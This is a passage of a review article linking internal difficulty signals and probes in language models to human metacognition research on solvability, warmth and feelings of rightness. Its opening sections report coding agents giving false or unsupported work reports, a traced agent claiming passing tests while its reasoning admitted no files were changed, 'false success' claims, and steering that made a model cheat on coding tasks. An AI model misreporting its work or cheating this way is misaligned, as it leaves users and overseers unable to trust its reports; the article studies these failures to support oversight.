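# Internal difficulty signals in language models and what human metacognition research suggests

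## What a difficulty signal is and how it differs from confidence

A difficulty signal is information inside a language model about how hard a problem is or how likely the model is to fail at it. An unresolved-state signal is information inside the model that its current goal is still unmet. Both differ from output confidence, which researchers measure from what the model produces, using the probabilities it assigns to its words, a confidence rating it states, or the agreement among its repeated answers. Psychologists have studied comparable judgments in people for decades under the name metacognition. AI agents now work for long stretches without anyone watching each step, and supervisors could use signs of trouble inside the model to detect when an agent's own report leaves something out.

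A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs, might change some code, fail the tests, and repeat this several times before reporting that the problem is solved. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real exchange in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. A user complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables and wrote that the tables would now exist when other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only when challenged, and found that it discarded every database command because each began with a comment.

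Misleading reports are common. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from real coding sessions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on review tasks with a list of required files. The agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 68% of runs, and 59 to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading report.

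When the agent wrote that the tables would exist, its internal numbers may have contained no sign of the discarded commands. If so, the report was an honest mistake, and no measurement of those numbers could have caught it. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, includes a coding trace at the other extreme. In its reasoning, the agent stated that the implementation was not complete because it had changed no files, but its final report said that all tests were passing and the work was ready for release. An overseer who can read the reasoning needs no special tools to catch this. Internal signals are worth studying for the cases in between, where the information is present in the model's numbers but absent from everything it writes.

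### Three quantities that come apart

Three questions about the database agent sound alike: how hard this bug is for it, how likely its current attempt is to be right, and whether the bug is still there.

Difficulty is relative to a solver. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a model by the expected success rate, which is estimated as the share of correct answers when the model attempts the problem many times. This share often falls between 0 and 1 because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary between runs. The team made 5 attempts per problem with their largest model and 50 with the smaller ones. Difficulty for a model can differ from difficulty for people, which the team took from students' results in a mathematics competition. It also depends on how many attempts the model gets and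 how they are scored. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, then ten independent attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. But if the ten attempts vote on a single answer and the wrong attempts agree with one another, the model will nearly always fail.

The chance that this particular attempt is right starts equal to the success rate and changes as the attempt proceeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent would repair the database in 10 attempts out of 100. It opens the setup routine and finds the discarded commands in 8 of the 10 successful attempts and in 2 of the 90 failed ones. An attempt that has reached this discovery therefore has an 80% chance of succeeding, and an attempt that never reaches it has 2 chances in 90, or about 2%. The tables remain missing until a working repair is in place, however promising the attempt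 looks.

| Moment | Success rate on this problem | Chance this attempt ends right | Goal met now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bug, before the attempt starts | 10% | 10% | No |
| Hard bug, after finding the discarded commands | 10% | 80% | No |
| Hard bug, after a working repair | 10% | 100% | Yes |
| Easy bug, halfway through a routine fix | 95% | about 95% | No |
| Easy bug, after editing the wrong file and stopping | 95% | 0% | No |

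An observer who saw only the difficulty signal would doubt the one attempt in ten that succeeds on a hard task, and would miss the easy bug that the agent left unfixed. Agents do sometimes report success on easy tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied "false success", where an agent claims completion but the state of the software contradicts it. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 76% of the failures among agents that explicitly signal when they are done. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, because agents declared them finished after very little exploration.

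### Reading a model from the inside

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this process as additive. Each layer takes the list from the layer below, adds information from other tokens in the text (a step called attention), and then adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

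Hidden states hold more information than the model's choice of token reveals. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists what researchers have recovered from them, including grammatical structure, facts about the world and even the correct answer when the model gave a false one. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. An overseer can read this reasoning, but it consists of tokens that the model picked, and each token came with hidden states of its own.

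The usual instrument for reading a hidden state is a linear probe, a very small model that a researcher trains separately. To predict failure, the researcher collects hidden states from many attempts, labels each attempt as failed or successful, and fits the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any number to one between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with weights w = (1.0, 0.5, −0.8) and b = 0.3, w·h + b is −1.4 and the probe gives about a 20% chance of failure. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on attempts it was not trained on. Lugoloobi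 and colleagues also had to choose which layer and which token near the end of the prompt to read, and they did so by trying the options.

The standard score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a probe gives three failed attempts failure scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful attempts 0.5 and 0.1, it ranks the failed attempt higher in five of the six possible pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, so its AUROC is about 0.83.

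A high score does not show whether a probe has picked up the difficulty of the problem or how a particular attempt is going. Suppose a test set contains one attempt at each of many problems, and the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that can only tell the easy problems from the hard ones would predict which attempts fail with an AUROC of about 0.93, but it would score 0.5, or chance, within either group.

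A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units. One unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and the last holds k. The output copies the unit with the full sum and ignores the other two. A probe on the unit holding i + j recovers that sum perfectly, yet removing the unit would not change the network's output. The same gap between what a probe can recover and what the model uses appears in real language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe trained on a model's final layer, using trials on which the model had output the wrong value from a list. In one demanding condition, the probe recovered the correct value 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing.

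Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough probe can succeed by learning quirks of its data, so they recommend retraining it on randomly assigned labels to see how much of its accuracy remains. They also caution that a probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent, since a more expressive probe might find it.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change that information and see how the model's behavior changes. In steering, they add a direction v to the hidden states while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the direction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling a given emotion, averaged the hidden states over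 those stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get one direction per emotion. Then they had the model choose between pairs of activities, steering on half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. These effects show that the directions have some causal influence on the model's choices. The Decoder reports that steering with a "desperate" direction also made the model cheat more often on coding tasks, sometimes while its reasoning looked calm.

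Steering also has weaknesses. According to Barez and colleagues, a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another, and steering along it can disturb several things at once. If removing a direction produces no visible change, that proves little, because the model may carry the same information elsewhere.

### The forms of output confidence

Output confidence can be estimated without access to a model's internals. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 estimation methods into three families, and *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a simple version of each family.

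The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model gets the question and its own answer and replies with a number, such as 85 out of 100. A researcher can also compute the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to its answer's tokens, which is exp((1/m) Σ ln pᵢ) for an answer of m tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.71. A third method is to ask the model the question n times and take the share of runs that give the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. Some methods combine these approaches. In P(True), which *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses, the model judges whether its own answer is true or false, and the probability it assigns to "true" is the confidence.

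Token probabilities, agreement between runs, and stated ratings can all mislead. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that token probabilities do not always track meaning. For example, a model that could write either "10" or "ten" will give each a low probability even though it has no doubt about the quantity. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer either, since ten runs can repeat the same mistake. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked simply to rate their confidence as a percentage gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

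A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates, so about 70% of the answers a model rates at 70% should be correct. Resolution, measured by AUROC, is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model that states 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no resolution. A model that states 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong has perfect resolution, but if half its answers are wrong, it is badly calibrated. An overseer needs resolution to pick the ten most doubtful reports out of a hundred, and calibration to estimate how many of the hundred are bad. Because either can improve without the other, evaluations such as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) score the two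 separately.

Difficulty signals differ from all these measures in when they are available and what they can be about. Token probabilities need an answer to score, and agreement needs many answers, but a hidden state is available at the end of the prompt, before the model has produced any of its reply. Confidence in an answer is also about the answer, so it need not track whether the problem was hard, and in a long task it may be a poor guide to whether the server is still returning errors. A probe might still find nothing extra and just read, a little earlier, the same quantity that the model would later have stated as a percentage. Only a direct comparison would show whether this is the case.

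### Monitoring and control in people

Psychologists studied the problem of information that exists but may not be used long before researchers trained probes on language models. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how the work is going. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who reads, organizes and memorizes the material at the object level and tracks and adjusts those activities at the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an action. Nelson and Narens also described a "spylike" mechanism, which receives information about a process but has no control over it. A language model with a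 readable difficulty signal that no later step uses would be such a mechanism.

Nelson and Narens examined people's statements about their own minds for distortions, as a specialist in optics examines a telescope, instead of trusting them as early astronomers trusted what they saw through one. This approach suits a language model's confidence ratings equally well.

Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the scheme from memory research to reasoning and problem solving. They describe six judgments people make in the course of working on a problem, and illustrate most of them with an engineer designing a bridge. Before starting, she makes an initial judgment of solvability, expecting to manage this bridge because she has built others. Her first design gives her only a moderate feeling of rightness, so she looks for a better one. Her intermediate confidence in the second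 design is higher, but still lower than she wants. Then she realizes that it will exceed the budget, and has a strong feeling of error. She calls a colleague, finds other materials, and ends with enough final confidence to move on. If she had given up, she would have made a final judgment of solvability, an estimate of whether the problem can still be solved, perhaps by someone else.

Each judgment may affect what a person does next. In a handbook chapter, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) link solvability and the feeling of rightness to the decision to start thinking hard, and the feeling of rightness and intermediate confidence to the decision to stop. It is uncertain whether the feeling of error has a similar effect, because participants in the experiments had no chance to correct their answers. The accuracy of these judgments is a separate question.

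The time course suggests where to look in a language model.

| Judgment in people | What it estimates | Decision it may inform | Where to read a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial judgment of solvability | Whether the problem can be solved | Try, give up or seek help | End of the prompt |
| Feeling of rightness | Whether the first answer to come to mind is right | Accept it or rethink | First reasoning step |
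| Intermediate confidence | Whether the current candidate is right | Continue, switch strategy or answer | Later steps, or later turns of an agent |
| Feeling of error | Whether something went wrong | Unclear | Just after the answer |
| Final confidence | Whether the chosen answer is right | Submit it or say "don't know" | Just after the answer |
| Final judgment of solvability | Whether an abandoned problem can still be solved | Persist, seek help or drop it | After the model gives up |

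Researchers already take readings at some of these positions. Lugoloobi and colleagues place their probes at the end of the prompt. Sofroniew and colleagues take readings at the last token before the model's reply. They found that emotion readings there predicted those in the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message did (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59). The position just after the answer is also promising, because *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work in which a model computed its confidence while answering and stored it at positions next to the answer, before anyone asked for a rating.

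The table has no row for the unresolved-state signal, because all six judgments are estimates of success and none simply registers that the goal is unmet. The closest match is in Nelson and Narens's account of studying, in which a learner sets a standard of mastery, compares their current learning with it, and keeps studying until they reach it. A coding agent that kept working until its tests passed would follow the same loop.

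The match between people and models is functional. A hidden state at the end of a prompt comes at the same point in the work as a person's initial judgment of solvability, and it could inform the same decision. None of these measurements can show whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues make the same distinction for emotions, calling the patterns they found functional and stating that these do not imply subjective experience. Their results also suggest that the mechanism differs between people and models. They found no emotional state of the assistant that persisted in the model's activity from token to token. Instead, the emotion directions tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the current stretch of text, and the model could retrieve earlier values through attention. If difficulty signals behave the same way, a probe that samples a single token of a long task could easily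 miss a signal that was clear a few lines earlier.

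## How accurate people's feelings about unsolved problems are

People can often tell, a little better than chance, whether a problem they haven't solved is solvable and whether they will solve it. Their accuracy depends on the kind of problem and when they judge it. Some feelings are misleading. On puzzles that need a sudden insight, a steadily growing feeling of being close to the solution has been more common before wrong answers than before right ones.

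### Before the attempt

To study initial judgments of solvability, researchers mix solvable problems with unsolvable ones that look similar, show each problem too briefly for people to solve it, and ask whether it can be solved. *Initial judgment of solvability in non-verbal problems* (Lauterman and Ackerman, 2019) used Raven's matrices, which are three-by-three grids of figures with the last figure missing. The solver works out the rules behind the rows and columns and picks the missing figure. Lauterman and Ackerman made some matrices unsolvable by swapping figures, which broke the rules. Participants had four seconds to judge each matrix and later tried to solve them all without a time limit.

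The quick judgments reliably tracked solvability in only one of two experiments, surprisingly the one in which the unsolvable matrices differed less from the originals. The difficulty of the original matrix also misled people, who tended to judge hard matrices unsolvable and easy ones solvable whether or not the rules still held. In both experiments, people spent longer on matrices they had initially judged solvable and were more likely to call them solvable at the end. First impressions may therefore direct effort even when they are wrong, although the same features of a matrix could have shaped both the impression and the later behavior.

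In a follow-up, *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), half of the problems were solvable, but the experimenters told some participants that a third were and others that two thirds were. They then used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, to separate people's ability to tell the problems apart from their willingness to say yes. If H is the share of solvable problems that a person calls solvable, and F is the share of unsolvable problems that they call solvable, then

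d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)] / 2

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, is zero for someone who guesses. The criterion, c, falls as a person becomes more willing to say "solvable". For example, someone who says "solvable" to 60% of solvable problems and 45% of unsolvable ones has a d′ of about 0.4. Someone who says it to 75% of solvable problems and 62% of unsolvable ones has nearly the same d′ but a much lower c.

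Information from the experimenters changed people's criterion but not their discrimination. Across 95 participants, the average d′ for matrices was 0.42 standard deviations above zero. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the participants did no better than guessing. The effect was smaller, at 0.28, when 90 other participants had two seconds to judge word triads. In a solvable triad, a fourth word forms a compound or phrase with each of the three, as "apple" does with "pine", "crab" and "sauce". These quick judgments did not predict how long people would work on a triad, whether they would finally call it solvable, or how confident they would be.

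Even these small effects don't appear consistently. Matrices produced no reliable discrimination in 2019, but the follow-up found discrimination with the same kind of matrices. An earlier study of word triads by Ackerman and Beller had found none. Other experiments suggest that people can sense a solution they cannot yet name. Bowers and colleagues (1990) found that people picked the solvable word triad more often than chance without solving it. The usual explanation is that the three words partly activate the solution in memory, enough to make the triad feel coherent but not enough to bring the solution to mind.

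People sometimes appear to foresee that they will solve a problem when they have already solved it. In the anagram experiments of *How accurate and predictive are judgments of solvability?* (2023), participants could judge each anagram "already solved", "solvable" or "not solvable", and later had up to 45 seconds to solve it. When the researchers excluded anagrams that people had already solved, "solvable" judgments still usually distinguished real anagrams from impossible ones, but they did not predict which anagrams people would go on to solve. Training with longer exposures did not improve these predictions and mainly led people to solve more anagrams during the judging phase. A probe at the end of a prompt may likewise predict success on problems whose answer the model has already computed, but be unable to predict it on problems the model has yet to work out.

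Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave people more time to judge and compared algebra exercises with insight problems, whose solutions tend to arrive all at once. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake in 60 days, and the solver has to find the day on which the lake is half covered (day 59). Each student ranked five unsolved problems of one kind by how likely they were to solve each one in four minutes, and gave a probability for each. The students then tried to solve the problems and repeated the procedure with the other kind.

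Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the accuracy of the rankings with a correlation called gamma. For a ranking without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so their results can be converted to AUROC, the scale researchers use for probes.

| | Insight problems | Algebra problems |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | 59% | 73% |
| Average actual success | 34% | 55% |
| AUROC of the student's own ranking | 0.54 | 0.70 |
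| AUROC of a ranking by the group's success rates | about 0.89 | about 0.80 |

The students were overconfident about both kinds of problem, and their rankings of insight problems were statistically no better than chance. Ranking the problems by the group's success rates predicted an individual student's results better than the student's own ranking did, even for algebra. The group ranking had a slight advantage because each student's own results made up about 2% of those rates. Metcalfe and Wiebe concluded that the students had no special access to their own chances. A stricter test would have combined the two rankings to see whether the student's own added anything. The results come from only 48 of 73 students, because the analysis required at least one success and one failure on each kind of problem.

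### Feeling warmer during the attempt

Warmth ratings record how close people feel to a solution while they are still working on a problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe summarize an earlier experiment (Metcalfe, 1986) in which people rated their warmth on a ten-point scale every ten seconds. On 78% of the insight problems and anagrams that people solved, warmth rose by no more than one point before the solution. Before wrong answers, it tended to rise more gradually.

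Metcalfe and Wiebe then compared insight problems with routine ones. Every 15 seconds, participants rated their warmth by marking a line that ran from cold to hot. Before correct answers, warmth rose more steadily on multistep puzzles and algebra than on insight problems. The gammas ranged from 0.23 to 0.35, depending on the experiment and the measure of the rise. This means that in pairs of one solved routine problem and one solved insight problem, the routine problem shows the steeper rise about 62% to 68% of the time, excluding ties. The average difference is real, but a single flat or rising record is weak evidence of how someone reached a solution.

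Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, point out that participants in the 1987 experiments had to be fully confident before they answered. Someone with a doubtful idea had to convince themselves it was right first, and their warmth ratings may have risen as they did so. This explanation for why warmth rose before mistakes fits the results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

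Insight problems and algebra exercises also differ in difficulty, in the number of steps they need and in how much prior knowledge helps. Hedne and colleagues avoided these differences by using one set of problems that people could solve with or without insight. They showed 51 students 32 short videos of magic tricks and asked how each trick worked. Participants rated their warmth between viewings and reported afterward whether they had had an "aha" experience, in which the solution appeared out of nowhere. On a 100-point scale, warmth rose by an average of 2.9 points before "aha" solutions and 0.3 points before the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is only weak evidence that warmth changes in the same way before both kinds of solution, because just 212 solutions had enough ratings to compare, and each of those had only three or four.

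In *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, Laukkonen and Tangen (2018) tested whether warmth ratings and people's own reports identify the same moments. Eighty students worked on 20 insight problems, rated their warmth every ten seconds and said after each answer whether they had experienced an insight. Participants with more sudden warmth patterns also reported more insights overall, with a correlation of 0.61, but the two measures agreed only weakly about which individual solutions were insights, with a correlation of 0.08. The percentages suggest slightly more agreement, since participants reported an insight for 76% of the solutions that warmth ratings classed as sudden and 51% of those classed as gradual.

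Laukkonen and Tangen explain the mismatch with the case of someone who feels steady progress on an approach that will not work, suddenly sees that it is wrong, and then finds the solution. The warmth record looks gradual even though the solution came as a surprise. They recommend using warmth as a measure of perceived progress, which can be mistaken. An overseer who sees a rising signal inside an AI agent would need to check whether the agent is getting closer to the goal or just getting further along its current approach.

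### At the first answer and when stopping

Many problems bring an answer to mind at once. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Psychologists study how people decide whether to trust such answers with a two-response method, which Ackerman and Thompson review. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider. Experimenters often set a deadline or give participants a second task that occupies their attention, to keep the first answer intuitive.

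People who feel strongly that their first answer is right spend less time rethinking it and change it less often than people who feel less sure. Yet the strength of this feeling may be only loosely related to whether the answer is right. Rethinking also changes fewer answers than one might expect, and people who end up with the right answer often had it from the start.

The longer people work on a problem, the more willing they become to settle for an uncertain answer. Ackerman's diminishing criterion model (2014) comes from experiments in which participants rated their confidence in their current solution every few seconds. Their confidence tended to rise with time, while the confidence they required before answering fell. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone might require 80% confidence after ten seconds, 50% after forty and 20% after ninety. If an idea felt 40% likely to be right,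 they would keep working at ten seconds but submit it at ninety.

Ackerman and Thompson report that people submitted answers with confidence as low as about 20% even when they could have answered "I don't know". Whether this is a mistake depends on the scoring. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one carries no penalty, an answer with a 20% chance of being right is worth giving. If a wrong answer loses a point, giving such an answer loses 0.6 points on average. Either way, an observer cannot assume that a person who stops has reached the confidence they wanted at the start. The same would be true of a coding agent that lowered its standard after many failed attempts.

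To give up on a problem, people have to judge that more work would not help. Payne and Duggan (2011) studied this decision with water-jar problems, in which people pour water between jars to reach target amounts. For example, jars that hold 3, 5 and 9 liters might start with 0, 2 and 9 liters and have to end with 0, 3 and 8. A solver may waste a lot of time finding out that no sequence of pours works. According to *Initial judgment of solvability*, Payne and Duggan's participants were less confident in calling a problem unsolvable when they believed that more of the problems had solutions.

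Researchers know less about giving up than about answering, partly because many reasoning experiments do not let people quit. Ackerman and Thompson see this as a gap, since people outside the laboratory usually can quit.

### After an "aha"

Solutions that arrive with an "aha" are more often correct. In the magic-trick experiment by Hedne and colleagues, 57% of participants' "aha" solutions were correct, compared with 37% of the rest. Participants were also more confident in their "aha" solutions, rating their confidence at 78 out of 100 on average, compared with 69 for the rest. Earlier researchers had told participants that an "aha" includes feeling fairly confident, which could have produced the link with confidence. Hedne and colleagues left confidence out of their definition and still found the link.

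*The Eureka Heuristic*, by Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, describes another experiment, in which participants squeezed a grip-strength meter as soon as they felt an insight. Solutions that came with an insight were also more often correct, and stronger insights were more likely to be right, but the advantage held only for problems that involve some unconscious processing. Laukkonen and colleagues count at least six studies with the same basic result. They suggest that the feeling signals how well a new idea fits what the person already knows, which lets people judge the idea without working through the reasons.

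Even so, 43% of the "aha" solutions to the magic tricks were wrong, and most of the correct solutions, 254 out of 414, came without an "aha". Participants were also more attached to wrong ideas that had come with an "aha". When they later saw four possible explanations of the trick, they reported choosing the one closest to their original idea for 63% of wrong "aha" solutions, compared with 51% of other wrong solutions. Experimenters can also make the feeling misleading on purpose.

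Confidence after an "aha" may also be less informative. Hedne and colleagues calculated how well each participant's confidence separated their correct solutions from their incorrect ones. The average AUROC was 0.64 for solutions without an "aha" and 0.57 for solutions with one, which was not reliably better than guessing. They took this to mean that people could not tell their right insights from their wrong ones. But the two scores did not differ significantly, so the evidence that confidence is less informative after an "aha" is thin. When they pooled all the "aha" solutions instead of scoring each participant separately, confidence was higher for the correct ones.

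### Separating judgment from performance

Solving a problem and knowing whether one has solved it are different abilities, but an ordinary AUROC for confidence depends on both. Suppose Ana and Ben each sort a large set of matrices into solvable and unsolvable and rate their confidence in every decision. Ana has a d′ of 2 and Ben a d′ of 1. If neither favors one answer over the other, Ana is right about 84% of the time and Ben about 69%. Even if both base their confidence on all the evidence behind their decisions, their confidence will separate right decisions from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.80 for Ana and about 0.66 for Ben. Ana's evidence is stronger, so her mistakes tend to be borderline cases in which she has little confidence.

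A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, one whose confidence used all the available evidence, would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that a person actually gives. Dividing it by the person's real d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If Ana and Ben both have an AUROC of 0.66, they both have a meta-d′ of 1, because an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would have the same AUROC. Ben's M-ratio is 1/1 = 1, so his confidence reflects all the evidence he had. Ana's is 1/2 = 0.5, so her confidence reflects only half of her ability to tell the matrices apart. She sorts matrices better than Ben does, but she is no better at knowing when she has made a mistake.

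The standard method requires a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct. It works for judgments of whether a problem is solvable, but cannot be used for open questions, such as how a magician made a ball vanish. For those, researchers can at least compare people or conditions with similar success rates, or consider whether a difference in performance would raise or lower the result. In the magic-trick experiment, people were right more often after an "aha", which should have raised the AUROC of their confidence. The AUROC was lower instead, so better performance cannot explain the difference, though chance still could. Comparisons between language models should also account for performance, because a stronger model's confidence ratings could have a higher AUROC even if the model is no better at monitoring itself.

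### When the feelings were informative

Ackerman's *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* explains why accuracy varies so much. People cannot directly observe the quality of their own thinking, so they infer their chances of success from cues in the task and in their own experience, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. Their judgments are only as accurate as those cues.

People often get better cues from trying a problem than from looking at it. In *The impact of the length and solvability of anagrams on performance* (2020), people's first judgments depended mostly on the anagram's length. After they attempted the anagram, their difficulty ratings also reflected whether it had a solution.

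Experience with a type of problem probably helps for the same reason. A student who has factored many expressions has some idea which ones will be hard, but little in the wording of the water-lily problem suggests that the tempting answer, day 30, is wrong. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly expect an expert's "aha" to be more trustworthy because it draws on more reliable knowledge. Their examples include mathematicians who felt certain of a discovery before checking it. Such stories are weak evidence, since people are more likely to retell insights that turned out to be right.

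Better calibration does not guarantee better discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a study that Ackerman and Thompson describe, training students on difficult logic problems reduced their overconfidence but did not improve their discrimination. Ackerman and Thompson also report that people who are overconfident on one reasoning task tend to be overconfident on others, while discrimination is less consistent across tests. Someone who can tell which of their algebra answers are right may therefore be unable to do the same for riddles.

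## What misleads these feelings, and errors people register but do not report

People judge their own thinking by cues, so an experimenter who changes a cue can make an answer feel more right without making it more correct. People may also slow down or lose confidence after a mistake that they never report or correct.

### Judging by cues

*Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) contrasted two explanations of how people judge what they have learned. On the direct-access view, people sense the strength of a memory, so whatever strengthens the memory should also raise the judgment. On Koriat's account, called cue utilization, people infer their chances of remembering from cues that usually accompany it. Some cues are features of the material, such as how closely two words are related. Others are conditions of study, such as the number of repetitions, or experiences during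 study, such as how easily a word comes to mind.

To compare the two explanations, Koriat had 32 students study 50 pairs of Hebrew words for five seconds each. Some pairs were closely related (cow and milk) and others were not (citizen and fox). After each pair, the students estimated their chance of later recalling the second word when shown the first, and they took that test at the end of the list. Half of the students then repeated the procedure with the same list.

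| Comparison | Gain in actual recall | Gain in predicted recall |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs over hard pairs | 29 points | 35 points |
| Second study of a list over the first | 30 points | 16 points |

The two changes had nearly the same effect on recall, but in their predictions the students gave the second round of study only about half the weight it deserved. This suggests that they did not sense memory strength directly. Koriat also describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan in which students practiced unrelated pairs until they had recalled each one eight times, but related pairs only until they had recalled each one twice. The students predicted that they would recall more of the related pairs, but they later recalled more of the unrelated ones.

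Studying the list again made the students' predictions less well calibrated, with average underconfidence growing from 5 to 18 percentage points. Resolution improved, from an AUROC of about 0.79 to about 0.84, excluding ties. Koriat suggests that the students had begun to rely more on their experience of remembering each pair and less on how hard it looked. But resolution improved almost as much for students who got a new list the second time, so practice with the task may explain most of the gain.

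Ease of learning is often a good cue to later memory. *Easy Comes* (Koriat, 2008) found that people remember easily learned items better. Effort is harder to interpret. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) distinguishes effort that the material demands from effort that a person chooses to invest. People become less confident about an item when it takes a long time because it is hard, but more confident when they spend longer on it because they want to do well. A language model's long reasoning could also reflect either a hard problem or a setting that makes the model reason at length, so length alone would be an ambiguous sign of trouble.

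People also overlook cues that would help them. In an experiment that Ackerman describes, some people typed their own answers to problems and others chose among four options. Those with options were right more often, but their confidence did not reflect the advantage. Similarly, Ackerman reports that when people read and solved problems under time pressure, they did worse on a screen than on paper, but their judgments of their performance did not reflect the difference.

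### Making an answer feel right

Answers that come quickly tend to feel right, but they also tend to come from easy problems, where people usually are right. Topolinski and Reber (2010) supplied the answers themselves and chose how quickly each one appeared, so speed gave no information about correctness. As Ackerman and Thompson describe the experiments, participants saw an anagram, an equation or a word triad, then a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions shown after 50 milliseconds more often than those shown after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not the solutions were correct.

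People expect anagrams they can pronounce to be easier to solve, but these are harder. For example, HIWEN and HNWEI both rearrange into WHINE, and people expect HIWEN to be easier. Jarrett (2015), in *Here's what we get completely wrong*, summarizes seven studies in which Topolinski and colleagues found this mistake, even among people with a lot of anagram experience. Participants also thought that pronounceable strings were more likely to be real anagrams, although the two are unrelated. They correctly expected short anagrams to be easier than long ones. The researchers speculate that people put less effort into anagrams that look easy, in which case the misleading cue would itself cause some of the failures.

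Familiar content can mislead in the same way. For example, someone who knows about roses may accept, without checking the logic, the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Ackerman and Thompson report that familiar content can make people reason worse while making them more confident. Confidence rises even when the familiarity comes only from something the experimenter showed people shortly before.

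These results don't show which part of a fast response makes it feel right. Response time includes both thinking of the answer and carrying out the response, for example by moving a mouse. Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, tested the effect of carrying out the response by slowing the mouse cursor. In each of two experiments, 40 students judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from the premises. On half of the arguments, the cursor moved so slowly that a response took about three seconds longer.

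Slowing the mouse made almost no difference to how right students felt their answers were. On a seven-point scale, the average feeling of rightness was 5.12 at normal speed and 5.10 with the slow mouse. In the second experiment, where students could not tell in advance which trials would be slow, the averages were 4.57 and 4.48. The feeling was more closely related to the time before students began to move the mouse. The sooner they started, the more right their answer felt, although the correlation was only −0.17 in both experiments.

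Stewart and colleagues conclude that the feeling depends on how quickly the answer comes to mind. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because none of them varied that speed. The researchers had also told the students that the mouse would sometimes be slow, so the students may have discounted the delay. Physical difficulty may matter even if waiting does not. In a memory experiment that Stewart and colleagues cite, people who wrote words with their nondominant hand expected to remember them less well, but remembered them just as well.

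### Producing an "aha"

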